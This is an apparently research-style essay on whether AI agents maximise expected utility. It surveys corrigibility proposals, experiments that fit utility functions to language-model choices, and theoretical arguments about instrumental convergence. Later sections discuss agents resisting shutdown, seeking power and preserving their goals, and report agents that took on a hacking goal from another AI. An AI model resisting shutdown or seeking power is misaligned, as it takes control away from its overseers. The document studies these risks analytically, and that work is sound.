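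Two proposals from 2025 deal with self-modification directly. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) has the agent score each action by the reward it would expect if it could also block all changes to its goal without effort. Actually blocking changes therefore adds nothing to the score and may take effort. The agent considers only its current step, so it has no reason to arrange a higher score later. Hudson proves that the resulting goals discourage deliberate self-modification. In experiments, these goals made agents accept correction in simple grid environments, and did the same for language models when given through prompts.

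*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks five goals in strict order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. A gain in the task can never outweigh a loss in deference, so the agent no longer prefers a slightly more productive helper that people can't stop. The guarantee extends to agents that create successors, and it limits the probability of a violation even if the agent's learned goals and planning are imperfect.

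## Language models: do their preferences fit expected utility?

A theorist can stipulate the preferences of a satisficer or a quantilizer, but has to give a language model choices to learn what it prefers. The December 2022 post gave general arguments about evolution and training for doubting that training produces expected utility maximisers. Since then, several research groups have asked language models to make thousands of choices and checked whether a utility function fits the answers.

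### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which outcome they would prefer, and allowed only A or B as an answer. They repeated the questions, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

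Because the answers varied, the researchers fitted a model in which an outcome's utility is different each time the system considers it. The utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², so

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the system should choose the first outcome 84% of the time. The researchers fitted the means and variances to some of the answers and used them to predict the rest.

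The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also gave more decisive answers and had fewer circular preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled trios of outcomes formed a cycle. To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery as a whole. The difference between a lottery's fitted utility and the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities shrank as models grew. The same happened when the models had to estimate the odds themselves, such as the odds of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

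Two of these measures differ from the axioms they stand for. Decisiveness differs from completeness because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences, and a forced choice can hide a preferential gap. Detecting a gap would have required slightly improved options, like the mint ice cream with chocolate chips. In the lottery test, the utility scale comes from how consistently the model answers, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's comes from the gambles an agent accepts. The model's preferences among lotteries fit expected utility if the lotteries match their averages on the test's scale, but even if they don't, some other scale might still fit.

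### Option order and averaging

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A whichever outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question has no option for it. They therefore averaged over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, and found that the utility function then predicted the answers better. Translating the questions, rewording them or placing them after long software logs made little difference to the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

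However, the averaging may create some of the consistency. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, covering six levels of severity in two presentation orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, some ranking of the moral principles agreed with the model's more likely answer to every question. The model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, the violation Grok had ranked worst became the second least bad.

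When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a clear and very similar moral ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the individual sets. Some invented numbers show how averaging can do this:

| Presentation | x chosen over y | y chosen over z | x chosen over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
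| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 60% |

In the original order, the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the reversed order, the cycle runs the other way. Averaging its preferences over the two orders ranks x first, y second and z third, although the model does not follow this ranking in either order.

Indifference could explain some of the reversals, since an indifferent model that always picks the first option will reverse every choice when the options swap places. But a transitive average doesn't show whether the model had a ranking. Wasson and colleagues took their probabilities from the first word of each answer, before the models could reason, so their results may not apply to models that think before choosing.

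Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, controlled for wording, order and labels in seven open-weight models and still found inconsistencies that they say no single noisy ranking can explain. Under the strong condition they tested, a model that usually chooses x over y and y over z should choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices.

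This condition follows if the noise is the same for every outcome, but Mazeika and colleagues let it differ. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The formula then predicts that the model will choose x over y 84% of the time, y over z 63% and x over z only 75%. This violates the condition even though the mean utilities give a single ranking, so a violation doesn't by itself refute the method in *Utility Engineering*. But a cycle of majority choices counts against both the equal-noise and unequal-noise versions. One model, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

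Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and that each answer comes from one of them. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single one. On the runaway-car dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required nearly five. If this is right, some language models resemble Garrabrant's groups of utility functions more than a single maximiser, although they may pick a ranking at random instead of compromising. But the same inconsistencies appeared when the models compared the populations of cities, which have a correct ranking, so the inconsistencies may partly reflect poor judgement instead of competing values.

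### Whether coherence grows with capability

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim about scale most directly, in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements. If a model prefers an outcome to a statement, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same statement. A model passed for a given outcome and statement if its chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the versions became more desirable.

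On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of these comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. The models understood which versions were better, because they chose the better one about 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly. Coherence did not rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
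|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The pass mark can be too harsh, because a single small dip counts as a failure. The lowest scorer, a base model that passed only 10.1%, had curves that rose very nearly steadily. The pass mark can also be too lenient, because a model that gives the same answer to all seven versions passes even if it ignores how good they are. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose average curve was nearly flat.

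The GPT-5.4 results are also a weak test of scale, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. *Utility Engineering* covered a much wider range, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Its trend may hold over that range but still be a poor guide to differences between recent models. In a replication reported in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), utilities fitted to seven recent models predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. The figure for Qwen3.5 9B was 93.6%, about the same as for the much larger DeepSeek V3.2.

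Reasoning had a clearer effect than size, though it lowered the score of one model, GLM-4.5. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and also found that models complied more when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, models often failed even basic requirements. However, some tests gave the model an explicit goal. A model that satisfies independence after being told to maximise money shows that it can do the calculation, but not that it has such preferences of its own.

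With reasoning on, a small Qwen3 model switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. It also strongly preferred a bet with known even odds to one with unknown odds. This resembles the usual response to Ellsberg's urn, but an expected utility maximiser could make the same choice if it thought the unknown odds were probably worse than even.

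### Portfolios and trained risk attitudes

Models can look much more consistent in a narrow domain. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and its standard deviation. The models always preferred an investment that was better on both measures, and their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1. These scores come from answers averaged over both option orders, so Wasson and colleagues' warning applies to them too.

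When choosing between two identical investments, most models strongly favoured the one in a particular position. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Economists call this a violation of the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is a different condition from the independence axiom. Buchanan and Foster didn't test the axiom.

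They instead assumed that a model values an investment with average return m and standard deviation s, both in percent, at

m − β(m² + s²),

and estimated β, its aversion to risk. This is the expected value of a quadratic utility function. Every model had a positive β. Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B towards chosen values of β, and its choices matched the targets closely. Suppose it can choose between a 10% return with a standard deviation of 10 and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30. With β = 0.0001, the values are 9.98 and 11.90, so it should take the riskier investment. With β = 0.0045, they are 9.10 and 7.30, so it should take the safer one.

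Training can therefore give a model preferences that fit expected utility, at least for one kind of choice. It can also produce choices that don't fit, as Thornley's experiments with trajectory lengths did in small agents. We can't infer from either result what ordinary training will produce when no one is aiming for a particular pattern of preferences.

### Choices from budgets, and bets

Economists can test for a utility function without estimating one, by looking for contradictions among the choices an agent makes from different budgets. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend each week. In the first week, apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. In the second week the prices swap, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 oranges.

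Each basket costs $10 in the week the shopper buys it, but would have cost only $8 in the other week. In the first week, the shopper could have bought the second basket and had $2 left for more fruit, so the first basket must have the higher utility. By the same reasoning, the second week's choice implies the opposite. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of choices contains no contradiction of this kind, whether between two choices or around a longer cycle, some such function fits them all.

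Bets can be used to test expected utility itself. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays $1 if it stays dry. An agent has 10 tokens to spend. When rain tickets cost 2 tokens and dry tickets cost 1, it buys 4 rain tickets and 2 dry ones. When both cost 1 token, it buys 1 rain ticket and 9 dry ones. These choices pass Afriat's test. But an expected utility maximiser that doesn't seek risk would make the first choice only if it thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only if it thought rain no more likely than dry weather. These beliefs are incompatible, so no such agent would make both choices.

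In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using tests like these to evaluate language models and to penalise inconsistency during training. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems in 2023 and found average consistency scores above 0.997 out of 1. The shopper would score 0.8, because the contradiction disappears only if we ignore baskets costing $8 or more. The budget problems given to GPT-3.5 involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, so there were fewer chances for inconsistent choices to appear.

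Andrews found no results on language models for the test with bets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that no study has run the budget tests on models trained with newer methods that allow cyclic preferences.

### From stated preferences to behaviour

A model's answers could fit a utility function perfectly even if the model did nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. To test whether models act on their rankings, Zhou and Ackerman asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate Chinese texts. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

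Judges who didn't know which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models were capable of better work, since what they produced after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. An expected utility maximiser that wanted the outcome, believed the offer and could improve its work with little effort would have done so.

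The models may not have believed the offer. Their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't ignore the stated consequences altogether, but training to avoid harmful requests could explain the decline. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models and note that other preferences or settings might give different results. They also cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

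*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in economic games. It fitted preferences to models' answers, then used them to predict the models' choices in the final round, when they had no later moves to plan for. The most consistent errors concerned how much money the models themselves would end up with.

Consistent answers also don't show what kind of successor a model would choose. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to favour their present values over changed ones, but that is a preference about values rather than about how to make decisions. An updating EU maximiser and an updateless one with the same utilities and probabilities could give identical answers to every question about kayaks, elections and investments, even though only the first would rewrite itself before a counterfactual mugging.

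## Arguments about AI risk that do not assume expected utility

The choices of today's language models don't settle whether advanced systems will maximise expected utility, so it matters how much of the case for AI risk depends on the assumption that they will. Arguments about AI risk need a model of agents mainly to predict that a capable system with almost any goal will acquire resources, resist shutdown and protect its goal from change. Bostrom expects all three because they help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This idea is known as instrumental convergence.

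*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help with many goals, the second is that many agents will pursue it, and the third is that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Most people could use more money, but many wouldn't rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. An argument for catastrophe has to establish the third claim, so a model that supports only the first is not enough.

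### Any behaviour maximises something

Knowing that an agent maximises some utility function yields none of the three predictions. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes this point with a robot that does nothing but twitch. If histories in which it always twitches have a utility of 1 and all others have a utility of 0, the robot is a perfect EU maximiser. In general, for any policy π that doesn't randomise, let

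u(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy π is certain to get the highest possible utility, whether it is a robot that always lets people switch it off or one that always fights them.

Bales shows that even an apparent money pump can be consistent with expected utility maximisation. For example, a diner who swaps pizza slices until they are back where they started may value pineapple most at the first swap, onion at the second and mushroom at the third. We can call the diner incoherent only if we assume that the timing doesn't matter to them.

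The usual predictions need a narrower kind of utility function, one that depends on the state of the world, such as the number of paperclips, and not on the agent's actions. None of the four axioms implies that an agent has such a function. For example, a share-trading program might copy all of a profit maximiser's trades except those that break the law. It forgoes some profit, but it is still coherent because it maximises a utility function over histories.

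One reason to make the added assumption is that developers can often measure results more easily than they can judge actions. A trading firm knows its profit every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Some defenders of the EU model also argue that a utility function containing rules about conduct would be complicated, and that training is less likely to produce complicated goals. These are claims about training that don't follow from expected utility theory. Bales accepts that such constraints could make the model informative, but they require the knowledge of future AI that the model was supposed to provide.

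Watching a system may not reveal its goal because, as *Math for AI safety* points out, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. A robot that lets people switch it off may want to obey them, or it may want to make paperclips and believe that they will soon switch it on again.

### Retargetable decision-makers

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) is the most developed attempt to derive these predictions from a weaker assumption. It considers any decision procedure whose behaviour depends on a parameter, such as a utility function or the rewards used in training, and examines how rearranging that parameter changes the behaviour.

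Suppose a robot can either let people switch it off or stay on and paint, cook or dig. The four outcomes have utilities of 10, 5, 3 and 0 in some order, so there are 24 possible arrangements. A maximiser chooses shutdown in the 6 arrangements where shutdown has utility 10, and stays on in the other 18. We can get the same ratio without listing them all. Each arrangement that favours shutdown can be turned into three that favour staying on, by swapping shutdown's utility with that of painting, cooking or digging, and no two of these swaps produce the same arrangement.

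In general, let p(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure selects an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. The procedure is retargetable from A to B in n ways if, whenever p(A | θ) is greater than p(B | θ), n rearrangements of θ each reverse the inequality. The procedure must be able to accept the rearranged parameters, and they must all differ, even when they come from different values of θ. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least n times as many rearrangements of any parameter then favour B as favour A, so at least n/(n + 1) of them favour B at least as much as A. In the robot's case n is 3, so the share is at least three-quarters.

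This definition does not require the agent to maximise. The table shows how many of the 24 arrangements make the robot more likely to choose each side under different rules.

| Rule | Favour shutdown | Tie | Favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the outcome with the highest utility | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Take the outcome with the lowest utility | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
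| Pick at random among all four | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Always choose shutdown | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The third rule is a satisficer. A quantilizer that picks from the better half of the outcomes behaves the same way if its base distribution gives all four outcomes the same probability. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for quantilizers only under this condition. Suppose the base distribution instead comes from people who choose shutdown 97% of the time and each of the other three outcomes 1% of the time. Even if shutdown has the lowest utility, the best half of this distribution contains 3% from the other outcomes and 47% from shutdown. The quantilizer then chooses shutdown with a probability of 94%, and no rearrangement of the utilities makes it favour staying on.

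Most of the paper's results still concern agents that score options by expected utility, even if they don't choose the option with the highest score, but the general definition is broader. For example, if every outcome is available for certain, Buchak's risk-weighted agent also chooses the one with the highest utility, so the ratio of 18 to 6 applies to it too. The ratio may not hold for agents whose decision rule treats shutdown differently from other outcomes, such as Thornley's shutdown-neutral agents.

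Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training, using the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player explores the rooms of a temple. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards can't make it leave. A better explorer that stays in the room to get a key will leave if its designers swap the key's reward with the reward for a sword outside the room. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, because developers want methods that can produce agents for many tasks.

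However, the ratio depends on what the goals are about. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it goes down a ladder. If the rewards are for the first move itself, a maximiser makes one of the four fatal moves in four-fifths of the arrangements. If the rewards are for what is on the screen much later, most arrangements favour survival, because a living player can reach many more screens. So retargetability, like expected utility, can predict that agents will avoid shutdown only with the added assumption that their goals concern later results and not the actions themselves.

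### Most possible goals and likely goals

Training need not have a 75% chance of producing a robot that stays on just because three-quarters of the arrangements favour staying on. Thorstad raises this objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, which covered only agents that choose optimally. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make the person a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most arrangements of the values favour a crime, but a decent upbringing is no more likely than before to produce a criminal.

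Thorstad's other main objection, adapted to the robot, replaces the single shutdown outcome with six harmless ones, in each of which the robot counts sheep forever in a different way. There are now six harmless outcomes and three others, so two-thirds of the arrangements favour the harmless side. If the number of outcomes predicts behaviour, designers can make the robot safe by offering it enough ways to count sheep. But counting outcomes was a poor guide in the original case too if a sensible agent would value all six about equally.

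This objection shows that the argument needs a reason to give some goals more weight than others. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* suggests one by considering which strategies are best for most goals with a compact description. A goal such as making paperclips scores all six ways of counting sheep the same, so dividing shutdown into six outcomes doesn't affect the prediction. But the theorem about rearrangements no longer applies. Swapping the utilities of shutdown and of making exactly a million paperclips turns a simple goal into a more complicated one, so we can't assume that simple goals favour staying on by the same ratio.

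Better evidence would come from the goals that training produces. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, but such an answer is weak evidence about what a system will do. *Math for AI safety* describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, a goal that came from another AI agent. This falls far short of seeking control over humanity, but it shows that agents can take on harmful goals that no human gave them.

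### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves more general results about power, but again assumes that agents maximise expected utility. On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries there. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance, could produce any pattern of utilities, and has zero probability of making all outcomes equally good.

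If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a randomly chosen agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. If that position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will accept some risk to reach it.

The second of these results doesn't depend on all of expected utility theory. In the stronger position, the agent can slightly improve the lottery it would choose in the weaker one by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Any agent that ranks all lotteries, approves of such changes and carries out its plans will therefore prefer the stronger position, even if it violates independence. This includes a resolute agent with Buchak's attitude to risk. A sophisticated agent with that attitude may prefer fewer options, as it did when it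 paid to remove the later gamble. A satisficer may not care which position it is in, because the weaker one may already meet its threshold.

Few real choices widen an agent's range in every direction, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict every choice without more information about goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and has an equal chance of each of the other three. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/6. The two positions are worth different amounts to different agents:

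| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants a position that protects it from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a position with a better chance of the best outcome. Ranking either position as more powerful would therefore not predict what both agents choose.

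The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is attractive whatever the goal. It tells us much less about an agent among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza together, each willing to go along with anyone's suggestion, all have absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

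Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts with random desires, and finds that rational agents tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their desires, though *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that they have to preserve them. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that agents tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney counts keeping options open as a kind of power-seeking, while Gallow doesn't think power-seeking is generally useful in this way, so they disagree partly about what to call power.

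### Where superhuman ability comes from

Another way to avoid assuming expected utility is to start from where a system's capabilities come from, as one participant did in the December 2022 discussion. In ordinary software, they come from the programmer. A language model trained only to predict text gets them by imitating people, so it might match the best human at every task without going much further. On this view, a system must choose actions by their consequences to become far superhuman, and the usual arguments about AI risk then apply to it whatever formalism describes it.

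Another participant replied that learning to predict a large and varied enough body of text could itself produce general intelligence, and that language models could far exceed human ability. A third pointed out that models trained on protein sequences learn patterns without imitating anyone. The first answered that those patterns come from evolution, which also selects by results. Progress since then is a poor test of the claim, because developers no longer rely on imitation alone but also train language models on mathematics and coding with rewards for correct results.

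Even if the claim is right, choosing by consequences doesn't imply seeking power over the world. Chess programs play far better than any human and search through the consequences of their moves, but they consider only legal moves and never try to hack their opponent's computer. The argument also depends on people building agents with a much wider range of possible actions. *Math for AI safety* cites evidence that this is happening. In 2019, AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person seconds. By May 2026, they did so on tasks that take about sixteen hours.

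### Active inference

One participant in that discussion objected that an agent can choose by consequences without maximising utility, and gave the example of active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In the version that *Math for AI safety* describes, the agent has a goal distribution g, which gives a high probability to the observations it would like to receive. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x). The agent chooses the policy π with the lowest score

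F(π) = the sum over all steps of (expected surprise − expected information about the hidden state of the world).

An animal whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it acts to warm itself.

Without the information term, active inference is expected utility maximisation, where the utility of a history is the sum of log g(x) over its observations. Any bounded utility function on observations can take this form if we add a constant. Like the claim that an agent maximises some utility function, active inference therefore predicts nothing about shutdown until we know g.

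An agent that uses this score can fail the successor test, which asks whether it would approve a successor that decides in the same way. The theory describes creatures that keep themselves within a narrow range of conditions, but holding a steady temperature, for example, is different from approving such a successor. Suppose the agent can look twice at a hidden coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails and never changes. The second look adds 0.3 to its expected surprise.

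Before the first look, the formula assigns the second look an information value of log 2, or about 0.69, because it does not account for what the first look will reveal. Looking twice therefore scores better than looking once. If the agent recalculates after the first look, it already knows how the coin landed, so a second look would add no information and the agent declines it. At the start, the agent would prefer a successor committed to looking twice over one that recalculated as it does. It could avoid this conflict by keeping to its original plan, or by dropping the information term and becoming an EU maximiser.

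### Expected utility as a stand-in

"Expected utility maximiser" can also be read more loosely, as a stand-in for however a stable superintelligence would make decisions. We then don't have to prove that it will satisfy the axioms, but we also can't assume that theorems about EU maximisers apply to it, so we have to check which assumptions each inference uses. An agent that violates independence can still have reason to seek all-purpose resources if it keeps to its plans. The rule that free information is never worth refusing can fail, as it did for the sophisticated agent with Allais preferences. This reading also leaves open whether a stable superintelligence would have a utility function at all. Garrabrant doubts that updateless agents need one.

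Defenders of the EU model can reply that a wider class of agents has fewer properties in common, so we can infer less about them. If we know only that a satisficer wants at least 9 paperclips, we can't predict whether it will run a small factory or seize the town's steel. For the paperclip maximiser with an expected 820 paperclips, we could calculate exactly which bribes it would accept to change its goal. The theorem about retargetable agents covers far more kinds of agent, but we can't use it to work out how much any of them would sacrifice to avoid shutdown.

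Bales thinks the choice between precision and breadth is unnecessary, even though the argument from exploitation fails. The argument has no money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any risk of disaster, however small, which may be a poor bargain but isn't a certain loss. Bales also doubts that advanced AI will avoid every money pump, because avoiding them all takes effort that may be more useful elsewhere. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences and still do well, and real fraudsters usually rely on lies instead of exploiting such preferences.

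An agent with circular preferences can also have some reason not to repair them. If the diner's successor consistently ranked onion first and mushroom last, the successor would pay to swap mushroom for onion, which the diner considers a change for the worse.

According to Bales, there is still a weaker pressure towards behaving like an EU maximiser, strongest where exploitation is a real risk. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences works when the aim is to predict behaviour. He recommends using expected utility alongside informal accounts of goal-directed behaviour, game theory for dealings between agents, and models from cognitive science. If several of these models predict that a system will resist shutdown, the prediction doesn't depend on the axioms of any one of them. But their agreement is weaker evidence if they all assume that the system cares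 about the state of the world and not about how it acts.
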